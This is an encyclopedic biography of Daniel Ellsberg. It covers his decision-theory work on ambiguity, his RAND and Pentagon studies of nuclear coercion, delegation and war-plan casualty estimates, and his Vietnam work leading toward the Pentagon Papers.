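# Daniel Ellsberg: decision theorist, nuclear war planner and source of the Pentagon Papers

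## Harvard, the Marines and the theory of choice under uncertainty, 1948–1962

Daniel Ellsberg (1931–2023) was an American economist and military analyst who spent the second half of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons and official secrecy. In 1961 he published the Ellsberg paradox, a puzzle about bets on coloured balls that the leading theory of rational choice cannot explain. Outside economics, he is best known for giving the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, to the press in 1971. In the years between, he worked on plans for nuclear war and then on Vietnam.

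His main employer in those years was the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California. The US Army Air Forces set it up at the end of the Second World War so that civilian scientists could work on military problems. The Air Force remained its client through Project RAND, a research programme that also supported Ellsberg's doctoral work. His colleagues included the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Thomas Schelling, both leading game theorists.

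### From Harvard to the Marines

Ellsberg entered Harvard on a scholarship in 1948 and graduated in economics in 1952. His undergraduate thesis dealt with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who had revived the eighteenth-century idea of expected utility in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). An option's expected utility is the sum of the values a person places on its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a person might have to choose between $40 for certain and a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. If $100 is worth 10 to this person, $40 is worth 6 and $0 is worth 0, the toss has an expected utility of 5, so the person should take the $40 even though the toss pays $50 on average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that, when the odds are known, anyone whose preferences among gambles obey a few rules of consistency chooses as if maximizing expected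 utility.

Ellsberg spent the next year at King's College, Cambridge, where he began turning the thesis into two articles. The first, published in 1954, distinguished von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility, a scale for choices among gambles, from that of earlier economists, which concerned choices without risk. The second, "Theory of the Reluctant Duelist" (1956), attacked von Neumann and Morgenstern's advice that players in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss should choose the strategy whose worst result is least bad. Ellsberg thought this advice was sound only for someone who had been forced into the game and wanted to escape with as little damage as possible. His own rule of 1961 gives the worst case less weight the more confidence a person has in the estimated odds.

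Ellsberg served in the Marine Corps from 1954 to 1957 as a rifle platoon leader, operations officer and company commander, according to the biography on his website, *Daniel Ellsberg's Bio*. Some accounts start in 1953, the year he volunteered. During the Suez crisis of 1956 he was in the Mediterranean with the Sixth Fleet. He returned to Harvard in 1957 as a Junior Fellow of the Society of Fellows, which left him free to do his own research. RAND dates his arrival to 1958, but he spent only that summer there and took a permanent position in 1959. He received his doctorate in 1962. Moscati and Zappia (2024) note in their memorial essay *Between Worlds* that American academics of the 1950s moved easily between universities and applied research centres, and that RAND attracted Ellsberg more than a university post did.

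### Savage and the sure-thing principle

While Ellsberg was in the Marines, the statistician Leonard Savage published *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which extended expected utility to situations where nobody knows the odds. Savage inferred people's beliefs from their bets. Someone who would rather win $100 if it rains tomorrow than if it is sunny must think rain is more likely. Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy seven postulates, a single set of probabilities and a scale of utility can account for all of them. These probabilities are subjective and don't have to be based on statistics. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight had distinguished risk, where the odds can be measured, from uncertainty, where they can't. A person who obeys Savage's postulates chooses the same way in both cases, treating every uncertain event as if its odds were known.

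Much of Savage's proof rests on the sure-thing principle, the postulate that a choice between two options should not depend on outcomes in which both pay the same. Suppose two bets on a horse race both pay nothing if rain stops the race. A person who prefers the first bet should still prefer it if both instead pay $100 when rain stops the race, because the two bets still pay the same in that case.

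Savage offered the postulates as norms, and he tested a norm by asking whether a person wants, after reflection, to obey it. In Paris in 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais showed him some choices among lotteries, and Savage's answers violated the sure-thing principle. According to Zappia's *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox* (2015), Savage reconsidered, reversed a preference and said that he had corrected an error. Careless answers to a survey therefore could not undermine the theory. To challenge it, a critic needed people who understood the principle, saw that they had violated it and still stood by their choices.

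### The urn

Ellsberg admired Savage's construction but doubted its conclusion. By February 1958 he had a counterexample, which he presented to Savage in person. He published it in 1961 as "Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms" in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. John Chipman, who had supervised Ellsberg's undergraduate thesis, had already run an almost identical experiment with boxes of broken matches.

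The simpler version uses two urns, each holding 100 balls. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion. Most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but they prefer to draw from the known urn whether the prize is on red or on black. If these choices reflected the probabilities people assign, they would have to consider both red and black more likely in the known urn than in the unknown one, which is impossible if the probabilities in each urn add up to 1. Knight had considered the same pair of urns and predicted that a bettor who did not know the proportion would have to treat the chances as equal.

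The better-known version tests the sure-thing principle alone. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion, possibly all one color. There are four bets on the color of a single ball drawn at random.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
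| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg asked people to choose between the first two bets, and then between the last two. They very often preferred betting on red to betting on black, and betting on black or yellow to betting on red or yellow. Both preferences look sensible because each favors the bet with a known chance of winning. That chance is one third for red, while for black it could be anything from zero to two thirds. It is two thirds for black or yellow, while for red or yellow it could be anything from one third to one.

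No set of probabilities is consistent with both preferences. If *r*, *b* and *y* are the probabilities that a person attaches to red, black and yellow, preferring the bet on red to the bet on black means that *r* > *b*. Preferring black or yellow to red or yellow means that *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, so *b* > *r*. The person's taste for money cannot reconcile these preferences with the theory, since every bet has the same two outcomes. As the table shows, the preferences also violate the sure-thing principle. Within each pair of bets, yellow pays the same on both, and the only change from the first pair to the second is that yellow pays $100 instead of nothing. A smaller number of people had the opposite preferences, black over red and red or yellow over black or yellow, which also violate the principle.

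Ellsberg gathered his evidence by talking to people. In 1959 and 1960 he presented the choices as hypothetical ones to audiences at Harvard, Chicago, Yale, Northwestern and RAND, and gave people time to think. The economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson and the statistician Robert Schlaifer kept to the axioms, or said they would. Jacob Marschak, an economist, and Norman Dalkey of RAND broke them "cheerfully, even with gusto". Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, was inclined to break them but felt guilty about it. Ellsberg counted himself among those who decided on reflection to stand by their violations. He also included Savage, "when last tested by me", and added that he had been reluctant to try him again.

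Ellsberg's evidence is a poor measure of how common the behaviour is, because he published no counts and his subjects were colleagues with no money at stake. It supports his own claim much better, because Savage's standard was the considered judgment of reasonable people, and a few experts who understand an axiom and reject it are enough to show that not everyone finds it compelling. The report about Savage needs more caution, because he published no full reply to Ellsberg and went on defending the axioms, although in a later article Zappia finds him willing to consider a more realistic system if his critics could supply one.

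### Ambiguity and a rule for it

Ellsberg concluded that the violators were considering the quality of their information about how likely events were, as well as that likelihood and the worth of the outcomes. Guarding against the worst payment could not alone explain their choices, since each of the four bets can pay either nothing or $100, and a person who looked only at those extremes would be indifferent among them. He called this third factor, the quality of information, ambiguity. It is high when evidence is scanty or unreliable, and it can be just as high when evidence is plentiful but contradictory. His examples from outside the urn were the results of research and development, the performance of a new president and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent.

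His rule supposes that a person in this position has a best estimate of the probabilities but cannot confidently rule out others. With the urn the natural estimate is one third for each colour, while the chance of black could reasonably lie anywhere between zero and two thirds. Each bet then gets the score

ρ × (expected utility on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected utility),

where ρ, a number from 0 to 1, is the person's confidence in the estimate. The lowest expected utility is the one that results from the least favourable of the probabilities still in play. Let $100 be worth 6 and nothing be worth 0. The bet on black is worth 6 × ⅓ = 2 on the best estimate and 0 if the urn holds no black balls, so with ρ = 0.5 it scores 1.

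| Bet | Best estimate | Lowest | Score at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Black | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Red or yellow | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Black or yellow | 4 | 4 | 4 |

For every ρ below 1, the rule ranks red above black, and black or yellow above red or yellow, which matches most people's preferences. If a small sample from the urn raises confidence (ρ) to 0.75, the values of the two ambiguous bets rise to 1.5 and 3.5. At full confidence, the bets in each pair have equal value and the rule is ordinary expected utility. The rule also shows how much worse the odds can get before a person stops avoiding ambiguity. Ellsberg reported that many people still chose red after he took one red ball out of the urn. Somebody with ρ = 0.5 would keep choosing red until only 15 red balls were left beside the 60 others.

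A follower of Savage would object that this rule counts the bad possibilities twice, since the best estimate already takes them into account. Ellsberg gave that objection to an imaginary critic and had his bettor answer that an estimate based on so little information may do for pennies but not for important stakes. He also saw that the rule favours familiar courses of action, whose odds people think they know, over new ones whose consequences are plainly ambiguous, "even perhaps at high risk". He remarked that people's confidence in the familiar course may be self-deception.

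### Raiffa's coin

Raiffa published a reply in the same issue of the journal. Suppose you have the usual preferences, and he offers you two packages that depend on the toss of a fair coin. In package A, you get the bet on red if the coin falls heads and the bet on black or yellow if it falls tails. In package B, you get the bet on black if it falls heads and the bet on red or yellow if it falls tails. Whichever way the coin falls, you get the bet you prefer with A, so it seems you must prefer A.

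If the ball is red, package A pays $100 only on heads and package B only on tails. If it is black, A pays only on tails and B only on heads. If it is yellow, both pay only on tails. Whatever the colour, each package gives an even chance of $100, so the two are equally good. Raiffa concluded that the original preferences had to be abandoned.

Ellsberg answered in his doctoral thesis, *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision*, submitted in 1962 and published in 2001. He agreed that A and B are equally good but denied that his preferences committed him to A. By the definition in Raiffa's own textbook with Duncan Luce, one option dominates another only if it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in some. Here, a state of the world is a combination of a coin result and a ball colour. If the ball is red, A wins on heads and B wins on tails, so neither dominates. On this view, the coin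 changes the bet being offered. A bet on black has an unknown chance of winning, but using the coin to choose between that bet and one that wins on either red or yellow gives a known chance of one half.

After the toss, somebody who accepted package B and sees heads holds a plain bet on black, which Ellsberg would ordinarily rank below a bet on red. This raises the question of whether the holder would pay to exchange it. Ellsberg considered a similar case, with tickets in sealed envelopes, and held that a person who knew a coin had picked the ticket need not pay even ten cents to change it. That keeps the person's plans consistent, but it makes the value of a ticket depend on how its holder got it, even though the urn and the prize are the same. This is hard to accept, and it is the best argument for Raiffa's side. Raiffa's own argument, though, depends on the premise that preferences between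 single bets carry over to packages of them, which Ellsberg granted was plausible but still rejected.

Most economists sided with Raiffa. Zappia describes a short exchange of comments, which ended in the view that people who violated the theory needed to learn it, and then a loss of interest until the mid-1980s. Moscati and Zappia think Ellsberg's rule probably never caught on because it lacked a set of axioms comparable to Savage's. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler supplied axioms for a closely related rule, which ranks options by their lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities. Machina and Siniscalchi report in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (2013) that experiments have confirmed the typical choices. The strength of the effect is less certain. One experiment measured the number of red balls at which people became indifferent. The assumption that they treated the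 unknown colours as equally likely predicted their choices better than ambiguity aversion did.

### The thesis of 1962

The rule of 1961 could describe only cautious people. It had no place for the minority who preferred the ambiguous bets, and in the thesis Ellsberg changed it to let them in. The second term, which had held the lowest expected utility alone, became a mixture of the highest and the lowest:

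ρ × (best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × [α × (highest) + (1 − α) × (lowest)].

The new number α, which Ellsberg took from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, measures optimism. When α = 0, the formula is the same as the 1961 rule. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.75, the bet on black scores 2.5 against 2 for red, and red or yellow scores 4.5 against 4 for black or yellow. This is the minority's pattern, and any α above one half produces it in this urn. The formula covers more behaviour than the 1961 rule, but because it has two adjustable numbers, it rules out little. Ellsberg warned against treating these numbers as dummy variables but gave no independent way of fixing them.

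In 2011, fifty years after the article was published, Ellsberg wrote that he had never regarded his subject as "ambiguity aversion", the name economists had adopted for it. He thought people who sought ambiguity were no less reasonable than those who avoided it. The article mentions ambiguity seekers, and his thesis gives a formula for their choices, but the rule most readers saw in 1961 was for cautious people.

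Ellsberg read Allais only after the article had gone to press, and he came to find Allais's violations of the sure-thing principle reasonable as well. Allais's lotteries have known odds, and without ambiguity both of Ellsberg's rules reduce to expected utility, so they exclude choices that he now wanted to defend. He acknowledged this problem in the thesis but did not resolve it.

In the thesis, Ellsberg also drew on work he had discovered late, above all John Maynard Keynes's *Treatise on Probability* (1921) and its successors, to argue that a vague opinion is better expressed by a range of probabilities than by a single figure. He discussed practical decisions as well as bets on urns. In military research and development, he wrote in a passage that Moscati and Zappia quote, "uncertainty is the central fact". He explained that planners do not know the future environment, how their programmes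 will perform in it, or even what the nation will then want from them. In his acknowledgments he listed further applications of the theory, some partly complete, to bargaining and conflict and to "specific problems of political/military decision-making". He had already lectured on coercion in 1959. In 1963 he published a brief answer to a critic, his last article on decision theory for almost half a century. By then, work for the Defense and State departments was taking up most of his time.

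## Nuclear war planning at RAND and the Pentagon, 1958–1964

Ellsberg went to RAND partly because its analysts shared his interest in how people choose when they are unsure of the odds. They mainly studied nuclear war, where this problem was especially grave. An American president or Soviet premier who received an unclear warning of attack would have only minutes to decide whether to launch. He would start a war if he launched on a false alarm, but might lose his weapons on the ground if he waited during a real attack.

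He also thought the work was urgent. UMass Amherst describes him in these years as a committed Cold Warrior who dreaded nuclear weapons but thought the United States needed them to deter the Soviet Union. Like his colleagues, he believed the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). He did not learn until September 1961 that this was false.

### The art of coercion

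In March 1959 Ellsberg gave six public lectures at the Lowell Institute in Boston on what he called the art of coercion. In the lecture of 10 March, which RAND reprinted as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), he treated blackmail and deterrence as the same activity, influencing someone's choice by a threat. The victim can comply or resist, and the threatener then decides whether to punish. Suppose the victim would lose 20 by complying, 100 by resisting and being punished, and nothing by resisting and going unpunished. The victim should then comply if the chance of being punished for resisting is above one in five. But punishing usually hurts the threatener too. A government that threatens nuclear war over a single city would suffer terribly if it carried out the threat, so its opponent has good reason to doubt that it would.

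Ellsberg listed four ways of making such a threat believable. The threatener can irrevocably commit himself to carrying it out. He can stake something, such as his reputation, that he will lose if he backs down. He can make the victim unsure what the rational course would be. Or he can appear irrational, or actually be irrational, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was. Some of these methods also make him more likely to carry out the threat. Ellsberg made much the same point about nuclear weapons almost sixty years later, in the interview *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He said that governments had made an insane war possible by preparing for it to make their threats credible.

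In 1959 the Harvard student newspaper reported that Ellsberg had assessed the ongoing Berlin crisis in his lectures. He did not want them taken for political commentary, so he wrote to the editors that all six lectures were an abstract analysis of threats in bargaining.

### Critical risk

The third lecture was also abstract, but it was clearly relevant to policy. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Atomic War Possible In Spite of Danger, Ellsberg Asserts*, he argued that the Soviet Union might attack if its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, came to think there was some probability of an American first strike. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), a short paper based on the lecture, gives Ellsberg's reasons for doubting most people's assumption that both governments regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide and would never start one.

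In the paper each government can either wait or launch an all-out nuclear attack. Let v₁₁ be the value to Soviet leaders of there being no such war, v₂₁ the value of striking first and v₁₂ the value of being struck first. Let q be their estimate of the chance that the United States will attack. If they strike, they get v₂₁. If they wait, they get v₁₁ or v₁₂, depending on what the Americans do. Waiting is therefore better as long as

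(1 − q) × v₁₁ + q × v₁₂ > v₂₁.

Solving for the value of q at which the two choices are equally good gives

critical risk = (v₁₁ − v₂₁) / (v₁₁ − v₁₂).

Soviet leaders will strike if they think an American attack is more likely than this, and wait if they think it is less likely. Ellsberg used only symbols, so the numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | No war | Striking first | Being struck first | Critical risk |
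|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 70 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Vulnerable US missiles added in Europe | 100 | 68 | −60 | 0.20 |
| US weapons moved to submarines | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0.80 |

At the starting point, Soviet leaders would strike if they thought the chance of an American attack was above 30 per cent. The second row represents Ellsberg's own example, a proposal to put unprotected missiles at fixed sites in Europe. The missiles would do little to deter a surprise attack, which would destroy most of them, so the value of striking first falls only from 70 to 68. But if the Americans fired first, all the missiles would be available, so being struck first becomes much worse for the Soviet Union. The critical risk drops to 20 per cent, and a weaker alarm could set off a Soviet strike. Submarines raise the critical risk because they survive a surprise attack and can retaliate. If striking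 first were as bad as being struck, the critical risk would be 100 per cent, and the Soviet Union would have no reason to strike even if it were certain of an attack.

The missiles in Europe would also change American incentives. Suppose the corresponding values for the United States are 100, 60 and 0, which give a critical risk of 0.40. If the new missiles raise the value of an American first strike from 60 to 75, the critical risk falls to 0.25. Soviet leaders can see this, and may raise their estimate of q just as their own critical risk is falling. Schelling had called this kind of spiral the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Ellsberg credited the argument about vulnerable missiles to Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist, and described his own paper as partly an attempt to formalize Wohlstetter's points.

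Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist, saw some benefit in a strong American first strike, since it might deter the Soviet Union from lesser aggression. Ellsberg disagreed, but said that his objections were too long to include. His model does not treat lesser aggression separately, so it cannot settle that dispute. It also requires Americans to guess how Soviet leaders value different disasters. It assumes that those leaders assign a single probability to an attack, although Ellsberg was arguing at the time that people with poor information often cannot settle on one. He wrote that the model was at most "a machine for asking useful questions", and acknowledged that deterrence could fail for reasons outside the calculation, such as an impulsive decision or an unauthorized act by a subordinate.

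### The airfields of the Pacific

Ellsberg came to specialize in the risk of unauthorized nuclear action. In the autumn of 1959 RAND lent him to an Office of Naval Research group studying nuclear command and control for Admiral Harry Felt, the commander of US forces in the Pacific. He recalled in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* (2009) that the group visited every command post in the Pacific in 1959 and 1960, with Felt's permission to talk to anyone and see anything. At Kadena, on Okinawa, he watched pilots rush to ten fighter-bombers that were ready to take off within ten minutes. Each plane carried a 1.1-megaton hydrogen bomb, with about half the explosive power of all the bombs of the Second World War.

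The group was examining how an order to attack would reach such pilots, and how to prevent them from attacking without one. Under the fail-safe system, planes could take off on a warning, but the pilots were supposed to turn back unless they received an order to go on. Ellsberg worried that pilots already in the air might mistake an accident, such as an explosion at their base, for the start of a war. At Kunsan, in South Korea, he asked the commander of a nuclear squadron what his men would do. The commander thought that if one pilot went on to his target, the others would follow, according to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2018).

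This is one officer's guess, reported by Ellsberg, but the officer knew the pilots and would have had to rely on them. The date of the visit is uncertain. The journalist Seymour Hersh (2026), who heard the story from Ellsberg, puts it in 1959 in *Daniel Ellsberg's Nuclear Nightmare*, while the Carnegie Endowment's chronology implies 1960. Some accounts give 1958, which is too early because Ellsberg did not join the study until 1959.

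### Delegation

On the same travels Ellsberg learned that some military commanders, as well as the president, could order a nuclear attack. By Ellsberg's account, President Dwight Eisenhower had secretly authorized the commanders of major regions, in 1958, to use nuclear weapons in a crisis if he was incapacitated or they lost contact with Washington. Felt had given officers below him the same authority. At that time the link between Washington and Hawaii failed about once a day on average, as did the link between Hawaii and the western Pacific. An ordinary communications failure during a crisis could therefore give a local commander the authority to launch and a reason to think that war had started.

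The military argued for delegation because if only the president could order retaliation, an enemy who destroyed Washington might escape any response, which would make a surprise attack tempting. Ellsberg accepted that argument. Norris (2018), in *Daniel Ellsberg's Essential Truths About Our Nuclear Age*, quotes his later view that without delegation outside Washington "there would be no real basis for nuclear deterrence". He worried about how many people had the authority and how many accidents might lead them to use it.

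He also objected to the secrecy. As Wiblin and Harris explain, delegation can discourage an attack on Washington only if the enemy knows about it. Secret delegation still makes an unauthorized American launch more likely, without affecting Soviet calculations. In the 1960 model, announcing the policy would lower the value of a Soviet first strike and so raise the Soviet critical risk. But Soviet leaders who knew how many American officers could launch would also have had reason to raise their estimate of q.

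In January 1961 Ellsberg reported his findings to McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to the new president, John F. Kennedy. Bundy was particularly interested in delegation, but Kennedy kept the policy. Lyndon Johnson, Richard Nixon and Jimmy Carter kept it too, according to an account of Ellsberg's memoir on History News Network.

### A plan hidden from civilians

By then Ellsberg had also read the plans for general nuclear war, which were in an annex to the Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan (JSCP), the yearly war plan of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services. Thomas Powers reported in The New York Review of Books that the Joint Chiefs had forbidden their officers to show the JSCP to the secretary of defense or his civilian staff, or even to mention its name. Perkovich (2023), in *Daniel Ellsberg (1931-2023)*, quotes Ellsberg describing his main ambition in these years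 as "moving a few pieces of paper" from military to civilian hands. Ellsberg expected civilian leaders to change the plan once they read it.

In December 1960 the armed services combined their targets in a Single Integrated Operational Plan. The Joint Chiefs thought a general war would most likely start with an American nuclear strike during a conventional conflict, for instance over Berlin. They considered a US strike to forestall an imminent Soviet attack less likely, and retaliation after a surprise attack least likely. In all three cases US forces would hold nothing in reserve and attack the same targets, which included military sites and the large cities of the Soviet Union and China, even if China had no part in the war.

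The Joint Chiefs gave Bundy and Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, a tamer document and presented it as the war plan. Ellsberg, who remembered the original, warned the two men and borrowed a copy of it from a friend in the Pentagon. With Gilpatric's approval, he wrote a list of questions for the Joint Chiefs, worded as if the civilians had still not seen the real plan. One question was how the planned attack on cities differed from an attack intended to kill as many people as possible. Another was whether the planners held the Soviet and Chinese populations responsible for what their governments did. As far as Ellsberg knew, the Joint Chiefs never answered, but he thought the questions alone would show them that civilians now understood the plan. The university archive dates the list to 1960, but Gilpatric and Bundy did not take office until 1961.

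### Six hundred million

In the spring of 1961 the Joint Chiefs did answer another of Ellsberg's questions, which was how many people in the Soviet Union and China would die if the United States carried out its plans for general war. Air Force planners had convinced him that nobody had ever made this calculation, so he expected the Joint Chiefs to be embarrassed. Robert Komer, a member of Bundy's staff, sent them the question in Kennedy's name and about a week later showed Ellsberg the reply. It was a graph on a single sheet of paper, with a straight line rising from 275 million deaths within hours to 325 million after six months.

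Ellsberg drafted a second question, asking how many people would die in the rest of the world. The Joint Chiefs answered that roughly 100 million more would die in Eastern Europe and at least 100 million in neighbouring, mostly neutral countries such as Finland, Austria and India. Depending on the wind, fallout might kill another 100 million in Western Europe. Ellsberg put the total at about 600 million, or "a hundred Holocausts". That figure covered only deaths from American attacks, not Soviet retaliation. He later argued that it was far too low because the planners had ignored fire. Nobody at the time knew about nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause.

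He recalled thinking that "this piece of paper should not exist". It frightened him most that he knew some of the planners, drank beer with them and considered them decent and conscientious. He concluded that they would obey an order to carry out the plan. Even so, he was neither a pacifist nor an opponent of deterrence, and he kept trying to improve the plans from inside the government.

Nobody has published the graph or the later table. Burr (2023), a historian of nuclear policy, called the documentary record "elusive" and noted that archivists had not yet processed significant Pentagon files from the period. The figure of 600 million therefore rests on Ellsberg's account. He redrew the graph for a reporter in his kitchen some four decades later, according to The Vindicator's *Source of Pentagon Papers calls for more leaks*.

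Other documents support part of Ellsberg's account. In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs estimated that a full attack would kill 108 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). That makes 212 million, compared with 275 to 325 million on Ellsberg's graph. Deaths in later months may explain some of the difference. The Joint Chiefs also expected 2.6 million deaths in Poland, the most populous Soviet satellite, which is harder to reconcile with the figure of 100 million for all of Eastern Europe unless the two estimates counted different effects. A briefing that Kennedy heard in July, published by the National Security Archive (2014), gave a lower toll of 143 million in the Soviet Union and China after a month, but it assumed that the Soviet Union had struck first. The declassified estimates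 confirm that officials expected their plans to kill hundreds of millions of people, but not that they expected a total of 600 million.

### The guidance of 1961

Ellsberg tried to embarrass the Joint Chiefs to strengthen the position of the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, against the military. Earlier that month he had drafted new guidance on general war for McNamara, and he expected resistance to it. Bettencourt, in *Relation of current plans and posture to proposed requirements, ca. 1961*, describes a follow-up paper that Ellsberg wrote to defend the draft against attacks from the military bureaucracy.

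According to an unsigned history on Weapons and Warfare, the draft stated that the United States would not hold the people of the Soviet Union, China or Eastern Europe responsible for their governments' acts. US forces would avoid attacking cities at the outset but keep enough weapons in reserve to threaten them, and a command centre would survive to direct the war or end it. McNamara sent the guidance to the Joint Chiefs in May 1961 as the basis for the 1963 war plan.

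The 1960 paper helps explain the reasoning. If Soviet leaders expect to lose every city however a war begins, being struck first is as bad as it can be, which lowers their critical risk. They also have no reason to spare American cities. In a footnote, Ellsberg had suggested that the United States plan to destroy Soviet society only if the Soviet Union struck first. In any other war, US forces would attack military targets and try to stop the fighting quickly. Soviet leaders might then find striking first even worse than being struck. His guidance went further by seeking to spare cities at first in any general war.

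The new guidance gave presidents, at least on paper, an alternative to attacking everything at once. Ellsberg was proudest of what it did for China. When Powers met him in 1986, the first thing Ellsberg told him was that he had got China "off the automatic target list". The guidance did not end delegation or the American threat to use nuclear weapons first in defence of Western Europe. It also left a problem that Ellsberg had raised in 1960, that aiming weapons at Soviet forces instead of cities makes an American first strike more attractive and may make Soviet leaders fear one more. The guidance did little to change the scale of a nuclear attack. Burr reports that even the limited options of the 1980s required large numbers of weapons, and that officials did not get planners to produce less deadly options until late in that decade.

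In September 1961 Ellsberg learned that he and his colleagues had greatly overestimated Soviet strength. An official estimate in June had said the Soviet Union had fifty ICBMs, and some Air Force officials argued for a hundred. Satellite photographs showed four, all in the open at Plesetsk and close enough together for one bomb to destroy them. A Soviet surprise attack, the danger that had brought him into the field, was far less plausible than he had thought.

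### The Cuban missile crisis

This knowledge made him overconfident in October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy announced that he would answer any missile launched from the island with "a full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union. Ellsberg knew what such a response involved and wondered whether the speechwriter did. He called his friend Harry Rowen at the Pentagon and flew to Washington the next day. He spent the following week on two of the three working groups that reported to Kennedy's committee of senior advisers, according to his website page *Nuclear War Planning & Study of Crises*.

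During the Cuban missile crisis, Ellsberg thought war very unlikely because Khrushchev was so badly outgunned that he would have to back down. Rowen put the chance at one in a thousand and assumed that Kennedy's advisers put it nearer one in a hundred. Khrushchev did back down, and the day after the crisis ended, Rowen told Ellsberg that Paul Nitze, one of the advisers, had put the odds at one in ten and was among the more optimistic. This puzzled Ellsberg, since Nitze knew the military balance as well as he did. He came to find it more disturbing that decent men with a horror of war had chosen a policy that they believed carried a one-in-ten chance of killing hundreds of millions of people.

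Nitze's estimate was a judgement that the peaceful outcome can neither confirm nor refute. Later evidence showed that Ellsberg's reasons for confidence were inadequate, because it revealed dangers that did not depend on Khrushchev's judgement of the military balance. The Soviet Union had 42,000 troops in Cuba, six times the American estimate, and more than a hundred short-range nuclear weapons. Powers writes that local commanders had authority to use these against an invasion. Soviet submarines nearby carried nuclear torpedoes, and one captain mistook American practice depth charges for a real attack and considered using his.

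Ellsberg spent a year after the crisis studying earlier nuclear confrontations for the State Department, as the only researcher on an interagency project. This work and the week in Washington convinced him that the greatest danger was escalation during a crisis rather than surprise attack. His 1960 model had already allowed for part of this, because a government that is losing a smaller conflict has less to gain from avoiding all-out war. If the value of avoiding all-out war falls from 100 to 80 in the first row of the table, the critical risk drops from 0.30 to 0.125, even if neither side has added weapons.

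## Vietnam, the Pentagon Papers and the trial, 1964–1973

In August 1964 Ellsberg left RAND for the Pentagon to work for John McNaughton, the assistant secretary of defense who handled Vietnam for McNamara. The United States was backing South Vietnam's anti-communist government against the Viet Cong, communist-led guerrillas supported by North Vietnam. Ellsberg already doubted that this would work. In his memoir *Secrets* (2002), he recalled that on a visit in 1961 an American colonel had opened his files to him and persuaded him that the communists would probably win within a year or two. The colonel thought American combat troops could only delay their victory. Ellsberg advised RAND to keep out of Vietnam research and avoided the subject himself for three years.

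### From the Pentagon to the countryside

On 4 August 1964, Ellsberg's first full day in his job at the Pentagon, a courier brought him urgent cables from Captain John Herrick, who commanded two destroyers in the Tonkin Gulf, off North Vietnam. For two hours Herrick reported one torpedo attack after another. An hour later he cabled that freak weather and "overeager sonarmen" might explain many of the reports, and he advised a complete evaluation before any further action. President Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam that evening anyway. Three days later Congress authorized him to use force in Southeast Asia. Ellsberg thought at the time that there had probably been some sort of attack, but by 1971 he was convinced there had been none.

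He told nobody outside the government about the doubtful cables. In July 1965 he drafted a speech for McNamara defending the build-up of American troops. The draft, which he later posted with *Interviews and videos of Daniel Ellsberg on Vietnam/Afghanistan parallels*, promised "whatever is necessary" to keep South Vietnam independent. He later wrote in *Secrets* that he had put loyalty to the president and to his own career above the Constitution, and that he wished he had taken documents to Congress and the press in 1964 or 1965.

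For about a year after Johnson committed the country to war, Ellsberg hoped it might succeed. He volunteered for Vietnam and spent two years there as a State Department civilian, at first under Edward Lansdale, a retired general who had worked for the CIA. His job was to assess pacification, the effort to win control of the countryside. He drove out to villages to see for himself, often with John Paul Vann, a former army officer who distrusted official reports. He later testified that he had wanted to improve American policy and "beat the Communists for once", according to Famous Trials' *United States v Daniel Ellsberg and Anthony Russo*. When Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Saigon in July 1966, Ellsberg advised him never to talk to anyone in front of that person's boss, as Bass (2021) recounts in *Kissinger and Ellsberg in Vietnam*.

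Ellsberg went home in mid-1967 because he had hepatitis. By then he considered the war a hopeless stalemate, but so did most of the officials he knew, and none of them thought of breaking the law to end it.

### The warning to Kissinger

Ellsberg returned to RAND and worked for several months on a secret history of American decisions in Vietnam, which McNamara had commissioned that June. Thirty-six analysts wrote it under Leslie Gelb, a Pentagon official. They finished around the end of 1968. The 47 volumes contained about 3,000 pages of history and 4,000 pages of documents, and later became known as the Pentagon Papers. RAND received two of the fifteen copies.

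After Richard Nixon won the presidency in 1968, he chose Kissinger as his national security adviser. RAND prepared a paper on Vietnam options for Kissinger, and Ellsberg, who coordinated it, refused to let it mention nuclear weapons. Schelling, who had supervised Ellsberg's thesis, pointed out that the draft contained no threats either. Both men were theorists of threats, so Ellsberg was embarrassed by the omission and added one. But he doubted that a new threat could achieve what three years of bombing had not.

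He also wrote questions for Kissinger to send to each agency separately, so that their disagreements would reach the president. He had used a similar method with the Joint Chiefs in 1961. The more optimistic answers, mainly from the military, implied that pacifying the population the Viet Cong controlled or contested would take 8.3 years, while the pessimistic ones implied 13.4 years.

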